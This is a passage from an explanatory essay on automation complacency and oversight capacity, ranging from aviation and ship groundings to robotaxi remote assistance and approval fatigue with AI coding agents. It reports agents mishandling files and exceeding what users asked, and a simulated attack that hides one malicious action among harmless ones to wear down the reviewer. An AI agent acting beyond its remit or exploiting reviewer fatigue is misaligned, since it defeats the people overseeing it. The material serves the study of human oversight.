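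For half of the participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the remaining participants, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone knew that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed.

In the first ten minutes the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but in every later block the group whose routine varied in reliability caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed. That group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for the constant-reliability group stayed low. The researchers then switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

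Whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers. The constantly poor routine missed 70 malfunctions in the first 100 minutes and the varying one missed 45, yet people using the poor routine caught a smaller share of those it missed. A long run of successes therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that people would catch less with a constant routine, reasoning that they form an early judgement of a steady machine and then stop revising it, but keep reassessing one that changes. The results fit that idea, but the experiment did not measure what people believed.

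Performance may have stayed low partly because malfunctions were designed to correct themselves after ten seconds if nobody responded, so participants who were not looking never found out about them. Neglect kept these participants from seeing the routine work badly, much as distrust had kept operators at the pasteurisation plant from seeing a controller work well. On the *Royal Majesty*, too, drifting a few miles off course in open ocean had no consequences that anyone would notice.

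Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in total. The harm from constant reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This kind of complacency therefore seems to depend on competition for attention. It differs from the fading vigilance that worried Bainbridge, but the gauges malfunctioned more than once a minute, so the experiments are a poor test of what happens when a display hardly ever changes.

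### How much the machine does

The amount of work that people hand over also matters. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments behind the lumberjack effect ranked automated systems by how much they did for the operator and correlated those rankings with how well people performed. The correlation could range from −1, where more automation always goes with worse performance, to 1, where it always goes with better. It averaged 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

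The pattern was much stronger, at 0.68 and −0.90, in the six experiments that compared systems that only gathered or analysed information with systems that also recommended or chose an action. Only some of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second figure is based on very few experiments. One plausible explanation is that choosing an action forces a person to keep track of the situation, but the direct evidence is mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose.

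The automation on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty* was well past that boundary. The autopilot worked out where the ship was relative to its route and also decided how to steer, so the officers had no navigational decisions to make that required knowing the ship's true position. Researchers still dispute whether laboratory results carry over to a ship's bridge. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the behaviour of complex systems is essentially unpredictable and that designers should instead develop principles by observing those systems.

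### Following a robot that has just made a mistake

In the flight simulator, people mostly missed the failures. In other experiments, people saw a machine fail and still relied on it.

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room. For half of the 26 participants, it first took a wrong turn into another room. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit, but participants could also leave the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had seen it go wrong a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, some robots pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the route they knew.

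Robinette told The Christian Science Monitor (*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*) that the team had expected some people to follow the robot, but not all of them. The robot had no long record of success to explain the result, but its purpose was obvious because it was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot". In Lee and See's terms, participants may have trusted it for its purpose rather than its performance. They may also have judged that finding a meeting room and finding a fire exit were different skills.

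It is unclear how far this result generalises. Some participants may have guessed that a university would not put them in a burning building, in which case following the robot was harmless and perhaps polite. The experiment also measured reliance, and people in a hurry may rely on the only guide available without trusting it much. Wagner (2024), one of the original researchers, still maintains in the talk *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* that people tend to rely on such robots when they should not. The 2016 paper concluded that a robot guiding people in danger must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when it is malfunctioning. Bainbridge gave similar advice, that machines should fail obviously.

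### Watching the hazard and still crashing

Car makers often try to prevent complacency by making sure drivers keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The evidence on what drivers do without such measures is mixed. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, only some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on.

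Victor and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers who are watching the road will step in when automation fails. In three experiments on a test track, 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably for about half an hour. Then a vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag in the lane, and the automation did not respond. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders from the car kept most of them watching the road. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object. They were looking at it but seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

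The 28% could be inflated, because people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them come to harm, and a bag is not very frightening. Even so, a driver who is looking at a hazard cannot be assumed to be ready to act. Something similar happened outside the laboratory, on the *Royal Majesty*. The lookouts saw the lights and the discoloured water and reported them promptly, but the second officer, who had this information, still did not doubt the map.

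### A known fault at Mountain View

A driver may know exactly where a system fails and still be unprepared when it does. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling on a motorway in Mountain View, California, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. Near a junction, the car steered out of its lane into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit. It then sped up and hit a concrete barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. An earlier accident had damaged the barrier's crash cushion.

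The driver had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier before, yet he used it there again. According to the NTSB's 2020 report, the car detected no hands on the wheel during the last six seconds before the crash, and a game was active on his phone. The investigators attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond, which they blamed on distraction, probably by the game, and overreliance on Autopilot. They also criticised Tesla's method of checking that drivers were paying attention.

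This driver had good reason to distrust the car at that junction, and he knew it, so it would be odd to say he simply trusted it too much. His trust had the functional specificity that Lee and See recommend, but he did not act on it that day. Relying on a system with a known fault can work well if the person compensates for the fault each time. At Mountain View, he had to remember to do this during a particular few seconds of a routine journey, with nothing in the car to prompt him. He had corrected the steering there before, which may have made the fault seem manageable.

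Logging a fault gives an operator little protection if the system keeps running in the conditions that trigger it. Switching Autopilot off before the junction every time would have protected the driver better, though this also depends on the driver remembering unless the car does it automatically.

### When checking less is reasonable

It can be reasonable to check a reliable machine only occasionally, because attention is limited and an operator who checked it constantly would neglect everything else. Neville Moray, who ran the pasteurisation experiments with Lee, argued with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures while looking elsewhere. Researchers therefore have to work out how often an operator should have looked before they can call that person complacent.

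A simple calculation shows what this involves. Suppose each check costs k, the machine fails p times an hour on average, and every hour of undetected failure costs c. An operator who checks every T hours spends k/T an hour on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so it adds pcT/2 an hour. The total is

cost per hour = k/T + pcT/2

and it is lowest when T = √(2k/(pc)).

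With invented numbers, let a check take one minute, let the machine fail once in 3,000 hours, and let an hour of undetected failure be as bad as losing 6,000 minutes of work. The best interval is then one hour. If the machine becomes four times as reliable, the best interval rises to two hours, so a fourfold improvement justifies only half as many checks. If the ship approaches a dangerous coast and an undetected hour becomes a hundred times as costly, the best interval at the original reliability falls to six minutes. (The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. A drifting ship suffers almost none until it reaches a shoal, so the numbers only illustrate the direction.)

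This defence is somewhat plausible for the flight simulator experiment. The researchers had told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, and missing a malfunction had no visible consequence, so perhaps the people who ignored the gauges were being sensible. But participants whose routine varied in reliability caught far more malfunctions and did no measurably worse on the other two tasks. The others could apparently have checked more with little downside, unless checking took extra effort that nobody measured. Failing to check a routine that missed 7 of every 16 malfunctions is especially hard to defend.

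It works less well for the *Royal Majesty*. The officers were already stopping every hour to plot a position, and comparing it with Loran-C would have added very little work. The stakes also rose steeply as the ship neared Nantucket Shoals, one of the most dangerous stretches of the US coast, but the officers did not change how they checked. Most of their checks compared the GPS with itself, so they could not have revealed the fault however often the officers repeated them. In the formula, such a check incurs k and leaves the failure undetected.

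The argument is also about where to direct attention before anything has gone wrong. It is no excuse when someone else has already looked, as the lookouts had, or for the test-track drivers, who were already watching the object they hit. Nor does it cover a known fault at a known place, where the machine is far more likely to fail than average. The same reasoning applies to people who approve an AI agent's requests one after another. They may be right to skim the routine requests, but not one that is unlike the rest.

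The operator needs a value for p to do the calculation, and the machine's record may be the only source for it. If failures can go unnoticed, a clean record partly reflects how little people have checked. The officers could count three and a half years without a serious GPS error, but if they had seldom compared the GPS with another source, they could not know how many small errors the record left out. An operator who wants to check less therefore still has to make some independent checks, if only to learn whether the failure rate has changed.

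## How many systems and approval requests one person can check

An operator who knows how often to check one machine may still be unable to check twenty that often, because nobody is watching the others while the operator deals with one. A single machine that keeps asking for approval can also demand more attention than one person has. In both cases, someone has to decide how much one person can check before the checks stop catching failures.

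### Fan-out

In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a simple way to estimate how many robots one person can run at once, a number they called fan-out. It depends on interaction time, which is how long the operator must attend to a robot each time, and neglect time, which is how long the robot can then work unattended before its performance drops too low.

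fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a remote operator spends 10 minutes checking an autonomous ship's position, traffic and engines, and can then leave it alone for 50 minutes. Fan-out is 50/10 + 1, or six ships, because the operator has time to check five others before the first needs attention again.

The number of systems one person can check depends on that person's role. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote supervision, in which someone on shore monitors a ship and intervenes when necessary, from remote control, in which they control it in real time. A ship under remote control has almost no neglect time, so fan-out is about one. If an operator supervising six ships takes control of one, they stop supervising the other five.

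The formula's main omission is simultaneous emergencies, because it assumes that the ships need attention one at a time. If each ship needed its 10 minutes an hour at random moments instead, two or more of the six would need attention at once about 26% of the time. With three ships, the figure would be about 7%. Emergencies may also share a cause, such as a storm, a loss of satellite navigation or a faulty software update. If all six ships need 10 minutes at the same moment, the last one waits 50 minutes, so six is a safe number only if a ship in trouble can wait that long.

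The formula also doesn't include time for breaks or for catching up on what a ship has done since the last check. If catching up takes two minutes per ship, interaction time rises to 12 minutes and the operator can handle only five ships.

Neglect time also shrinks when a machine degrades. If worn sensors cut it from 50 minutes to 20, fan-out falls to three, and an operator with six ships has twice as many as one person can handle. The operator also has less time to notice that the ships have got worse.

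### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, mostly don't use scheduled checks. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request for help and a remote worker responds. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent questions about this work to seven companies. His office published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), and also published the companies' replies.

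Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gives an unusual road closure as an example of when a truck might benefit from a person's judgement. According to Waymo's reply, its remote staff wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars. Each request goes to someone trained for it, who might check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the advice. Unlike the others, Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour, when everything else has failed.

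Waymo withheld its ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential, but its letter contains enough numbers for a rough estimate. About 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. Some of those vehicles will be parked or charging, so staff time per trip is a better measure of workload. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 staff hours a week, or less than two minutes per trip. The average time they spend assisting each trip must be lower than that, unless they are never idle.

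That calculation gives only an upper limit, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate fan-out or tell how close the staff are to their limit. Markey's office treats the refusals mainly as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replied that the number of requests is a poor measure of its cars' performance, since the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. This is a reasonable point about the cars, but a request that a car resolves itself may still take up somebody's attention.

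The senator also asked how long a car waits for a person to start helping. Most of the published figures instead measure how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote centre.

| Company | Signal delay in one direction | What it disclosed about waiting or overload |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median of 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from abroad | On average, advice arrives "a matter of seconds" after a request. |
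| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | Staff take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from car to centre, 80 back | It tracks how long staff take to connect and resolve a request, but gave no figures. |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | If a car loses its connection completely, it brings itself to a safe state. |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | It makes fewer robotaxis available when staff are too busy. |
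| Aurora | Not disclosed | If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the road. |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Staff answer a queue of help requests. |

Signal delay matters most when a person is steering remotely. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Waiting in a queue could delay help far longer than the signal does, but the inquiry published no worst-case waiting time. If a power cut knocked out a city's traffic lights, hundreds of cars might ask for help at once, and Waymo's average of a few seconds does not show how long they would wait.

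The companies' main defence is that a car can reach a safe state without help. This greatly reduces the danger of a slow answer, though a stopped car can still block a road. Under its policy, Zoox also monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of available cars. This lets it match the number of cars to the attention available, which a fixed ratio of cars to staff would not allow.

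A wrong answer from a remote assistant can be worse than a slow one. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The published documents do not show whether the assistant was busy or tired. Waymo assesses its staff on handling time as well as correctness, which presumably puts some pressure on them to answer quickly.

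### Permission requests from AI agents

Many AI agents also stop to consult a person, more often for permission than for advice. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users can avoid the requests by turning on automatic approval. They then leave the agent alone for longer, even though the time it can safely work alone has not increased.

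Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, describes how users' habits change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is a stretch of work between the moment Claude starts and the moment it stops.)

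Anthropic suggests that people target their supervision better as they gain experience. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This would be a sensible way to use limited attention, particularly in programming, where people can test the results before releasing them.

The same figures could reflect growing inattention. Users may get tired of the requests, turn them off and step in only once the trouble is obvious. Interruptions would probably still rise, because users who have turned off the requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The rate could therefore rise from 5% to 9% while users catch the same number of mistakes or fewer.

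The reasons users interrupted Claude leave the question open. Claude classified the reasons for a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action.

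The most experienced users may also have been enthusiasts who were more willing from the start to let an agent run. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

The number of human interventions cannot by itself show whether supervision has improved. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic considers this decline a good sign, but it also considers the rise in interruptions among experienced users a good sign. These interpretations could both be right, since the groups and measures differ.

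A better measure would be the share of the agent's harmful or mistaken actions that users stop in time. Researchers would need to compare this share between users with different levels of experience on equally difficult tasks, preferably following the same people over time. They would also need to know whether the interruptions happen in automatically approved sessions, which the published figures do not show. If supervision is better targeted, interruptions should come mostly around risky actions and before any damage, and missed errors should not become more common as automatic approval spreads. If users are becoming inattentive, interruptions should come mostly after visible trouble, and more hidden errors should go unnoticed.

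Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so it probably has enough data for some of these comparisons. But mistakes that nobody noticed will not show up in logs of users' behaviour, so researchers would have to plant errors or audit finished work to study them.

### Approval fatigue

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make the consequences clear. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. These numbers come only from cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how risky automatic approval is in general.

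Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to ask whether sending more actions to a person always makes an agent safer. Software gave each of 125 actions a risk score, then either let the action proceed or escalated it to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests, called the capacity. After that, fatigue set in:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (requests beyond capacity)

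The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action never fell below 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch only one dangerous action in five from the 65th request onwards. Escalating too few actions let dangerous ones through without review, but escalating too many wore out the reviewer. The safest setting was always to escalate fewer than all of the actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the software escalated everything |
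|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The percentages should not be taken literally either. Turan chose actions that were hard to judge and labelled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, a far higher proportion than most users would face. The simulated reviewer also never rested. The simulation does show that escalating every action can be less safe than escalating only some, provided people tire and the software is reasonably good at picking out the harmless requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports another simulation, in which the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue. It concludes that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones are important.

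One experiment gives some reason for caution about reducing the number of approval requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or rejected each action themselves, some had a model review the actions for them, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, and each could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

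The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to 10.9 on average, but people who wrote them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than people who were asked to approve or block each action. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, participants had approved 133 themselves.

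Fatigue does not easily explain this, because the people with the most requests did best. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone. Eighteen is also below two of the three capacities in Turan's simulation, so the two results do not contradict each other. The three approval systems differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show why the rules did worse. It does show that people can approve things they never asked for even when they get few requests.

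Some designs reduce the number of requests by limiting the harm an agent can do. One is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can act freely but cannot reach anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. In other products, the user approves a plan instead of each step, but most requests in current products are still a raw command on a single line.

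Approval fatigue resembles alarm overload, in which people receive more alarms than they can examine and begin to dismiss them. Attackers have long set off floods of alerts to hide a real intrusion from security analysts. Turan simulated a similar attack on an agent's reviewer by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack had a 40% chance of success with 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack began to succeed only at about 100 harmless actions.

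This can happen without an attacker. An agent or car that is getting worse may ask for help more often, and the extra requests can tire the reviewer just as the answers begin to matter more. A rise in requests is therefore worth investigating, even if each one looks routine.

### How people decide what to check

People cannot check everything, so it matters what they choose to check. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The practitioners decided what to permit based on how risky and far-reaching an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent, and where it was running. They were most wary of sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the task. Trust and time pressure also affected how closely they checked.

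These criteria are sensible, but people apply them to what they can see. The practitioners understood an agent mainly through its outputs, file changes and logs, and knew much less about the processes they couldn't see. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue. If an agent learned from such approvals to stop asking, it would be treating a tired user's habit as permanent permission.

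In interviews with 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, people described checking less when stakes were low, time was short or the AI had done well before. Some did this deliberately, while others noticed only after something had gone wrong. They often judged the work by whether the finished product ran. Mitchell and colleagues cite similar shortcuts among experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

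*Looks Fine to Me* then tested such shortcuts on 36 people who completed short programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a hidden defect but still passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

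In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory automatic check. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not expose that defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants got a result that exposed the defect but did not recognise it.

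A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the effect may be much weaker than it looks.

The researchers found no association between how often people used agents and how many of the hidden defects they found. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often because practice has taught them where to look. Beginners in Python, the programming language used in the tasks, fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups were small and the tasks artificial, but the results suggest that knowing the work helps people supervise an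 agent more than familiarity with the agent does.

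## How a system's degradation is detected

An operator who can check only part of a machine's work needs some other warning that the machine is getting worse. Engineers have four main ways to provide one.

| Source of warning | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing measurements | Readings from several sensors, or one reading and a prediction of it | The size of the disagreement, with an alarm above a set limit | Both sides share a fault, or the prediction is poor. |
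| Self-assessment | The machine's own model of itself and its task | A confidence level | The model leaves out whatever has gone wrong. |
| Input tests | Recent inputs and the data used to train the machine | A measure of how much they differ | Harmless changes set off alarms, and performance can fall while the inputs look normal. |
| Outcome audits | The machine's outputs and what really happened | An error rate | Outcomes arrive late or not at all. |

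### Comparing measurements

If two sensors that measure the same thing disagree, at least one is wrong, but the operator needs more evidence to tell which. A third sensor usually provides it, because the one that differs from the other two is probably at fault. These comparisons depend on the sensors failing independently. The *Royal Majesty*'s change to dead reckoning went unnoticed partly because the two positions the autopilot compared came from the same speed and compass readings.

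A machine with only one sensor can compare the sensor's reading with a prediction. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir built such a check for a wheeled robot (*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, 2024). Before the robot set off, a simulator predicted the range of positions it could be in at each moment and the probability of each. Every second, software compared the robot's measured position with the prediction using the surprise index, the total probability of all positions less likely than the measured one. The index runs from 0 (very surprising) to 1 (just as expected).

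If the simulator predicts that the robot will be 10 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a measured position of 10.5 metres gives an index of 0.62, and 12 metres gives 0.05. The software calculates an index for each of the robot's three coordinates and uses the lowest.

In simulated drives over a patch of ground that slowed the robot and made its speed erratic, the index averaged 0.88 when the simulator's map included the patch and 0.16 when it did not. It averaged 0.08 when a wall missing from the map blocked the path. The robot crossed the same bad ground in the first two cases, so the index measures how closely the robot matches the simulator's prediction, not how well it drives. If engineers kept updating the simulator to match the robot's recent behaviour, slow wear would become part of the prediction and never raise an alarm.

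The alarm limit is also hard to set. If the predictions were exactly right and the three coordinates varied independently, a limit of 0.05 would produce a false alarm in 14% of checks, or about once every seven seconds. In some runs, Conlon and colleagues set a one-metre minimum on the predicted spread, in case the simulator's predictions were too narrow. A wider spread also reduces false alarms, but it makes small deviations harder to detect.

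A robot in a surprising position may still complete its task, so in this design a low index triggers a fuller assessment, in which the simulator runs the rest of the journey ten times. The quick comparison took 0.003 seconds and the fuller assessment 46 seconds on average, which is too slow to repeat constantly. A more sensitive limit kept the robot's confidence level closer to what constant reassessment would have given, but the robot spent more of its time calculating.

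### The machine's assessment of itself

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "machine self-confidence" for a calculated score. Its framework has five parts: the likely outcome of the task, the quality of the planning software, the accuracy of the machine's model of the world, the match between the programmed task and what the user wanted, and the machine's record on similar tasks. The paper gives detailed methods only for the first two.

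Software assesses the likely outcome by simulating the task many times and comparing the results with a limit set by the user, such as finishing within 60 seconds. Results further from the limit count for more. In the version that Conlon and colleagues used in 2024, each run's weight is its distance from the limit plus one. If eight of ten simulated runs take 50 seconds and two take 90, the successes add up to 8 × 11 = 88 and the failures to 2 × 31 = 62. The ratio of successes to failures is only 1.4, even though 80% of the runs finished in time, because the late runs missed the limit by 30 seconds. A formula then converts the ratio into a confidence label from "very bad" to "very good".

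Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested whether labels showing a robot's confidence help operators. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a map that stayed dark until the robot explored it. Participants could switch at any time between steering the robot and letting it drive itself. They failed the task if the robot drove into a crater, but they could also abort it. Their bonus shrank slightly with each manual move, more with an abort and most with a failure. In some groups of tasks, the screen showed the robot's confidence, based on 100 simulated runs. Some participants saw randomly chosen labels instead.

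Participants failed significantly less often with real labels than with none. The researchers call the effect moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test result and sample size imply about 0.15, which is small. Participants also aborted more often when they saw a label, which probably explains some of the drop in failures. Aborting more often is still good judgement if losing a robot is worse than abandoning its mission.

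It is less clear whether the content of the labels made the difference, because the researchers' test of failures compared real labels with no labels and left out the random ones. Any label might have made people more careful. Participants' trust did not rise significantly with real labels, though it was much higher for robots that drove well. In Yanco's robot experiments, feedback similarly improved how people divided control without changing their trust.

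Some participants in the experiment had a robot that followed its driving plan only about half the time and otherwise moved at random. As the researchers describe them, the simulations behind the labels assumed that the robot would follow its plan, so the labels apparently did not account for the erratic driving. A machine with damaged steering might likewise report good confidence because its simulator still assumes that the steering works.

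Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's self-assessment can be overconfident if its model is mistaken, because the model supplies most of the data for that assessment. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. They also know of no straightforward way to test whether a model includes everything relevant to a task.

Operators can compare a machine's confidence with its results using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores mean more accurate predictions. A robot that predicts a 90% chance of success on each of ten tasks and completes five scores 0.41. If it had predicted 50% each time, it would have scored 0.25. The score measures the accuracy of the confidence and not the quality of the work,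 so a robot that predicts a 0% chance of success on every task and fails them all gets a perfect 0.

Some participants in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) said that knowing a robot's actual performance on a task, and not just an estimated success rate, would help them decide whether it could do that task reliably.

Confidence calculated before a task also goes out of date when conditions change, so Conlon and colleagues later used the surprise index to trigger new assessments. They tried the updated reports with a human supervisor only in a small demonstration, which does not show whether updates lead to better decisions.

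### Inputs unlike the training data

A machine-learning model's performance on new cases is predictable only if those cases resemble its training examples. A change in the cases a model receives is called a distribution shift. An input test checks for one by comparing recent inputs with the training data. The test is quick and cheap because nobody has to check whether the model's answers were right.

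The size of a shift does not determine how much harm it does. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag across them made obvious changes, but only moving the digits within the frame, which a person would barely notice, consistently harmed accuracy. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

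Operators will find it hard to judge how harmful a data fault is from its size. In an example from *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), losing a whole group of data columns might have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating a different column could seriously damage its performance. A test that flags every change in the input data will therefore send operators many alarms about harmless changes.

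Input tests can also miss serious degradation. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulated decline in a classifier that used mental-health data. Tests on 22 inputs produced scattered alarms from the start, unrelated to how far the data had drifted. Statistical tests on the three most important inputs found no change even when the classifier had reached its estimated breaking point.

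A system can degrade when its inputs keep their usual values but come to predict different outcomes. For example, if a new strain of a virus makes a mild cough more dangerous, a model that estimates risk from symptoms will underestimate the risk to patients who arrive with the same coughs as before.

Other methods try to detect errors when the right answers are unavailable. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) favours tracking disagreement between models over measuring changes in the inputs, and offers a mathematical guarantee. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data have changed, and an operator who can't see outcomes can hardly verify those assumptions.

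### Monitoring the error rate

The most direct evidence of a machine's decline is that it makes more errors. Measuring this requires knowing the right answer, or label, for at least some cases. For a model that predicts an illness, the label is whether the patient turned out to have it.

Even with labels, repeated checking raises the risk of a false alarm, because error rates fluctuate by chance. If each test has a 5% risk, twenty independent tests have a 64% risk of at least one false alarm. Repeated tests on a growing record share data, so the risk rises more slowly. But in a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary test designed for a 10% risk soon exceeded that level when they repeated it as new data came in.

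They solve this with a confidence bound that is valid at every moment. An ordinary 95% lower bound on an error rate has a 5% chance of being too high at one check, planned in advance. An always-valid bound has at most a 5% chance of ever being too high, however often anyone looks. An operator can therefore watch it continuously and act as soon as it crosses a limit. The alarm rule is:

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance

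The tolerance is the largest increase in errors that the operator will accept. A shift that raises errors by less than this counts as harmless, and the test is designed to ignore it, even if the inputs look very different.

The extra protection comes at a cost in speed. Suppose the upper bound on a model's original error rate is 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, so the limit is 17.5%. The model has degraded and now gets 25% of cases wrong. For one planned check after t cases, a standard formula called Hoeffding's inequality sets the lower bound at

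observed error rate − √(ln(1/δ) / (2t))

where δ is the permitted risk that the bound is too high. With δ at 0.05 and an observed rate of 25%, the bound passes the limit after about 270 cases. A crude way to make the bound always valid is to divide δ among all future checks, giving 6δ/(π²t²) to the check after case t. These shares add up to δ over an endless series of checks. The alarm then takes about 1,600 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas use more sophisticated bounds that narrow when the results vary little, and so raise the alarm sooner.

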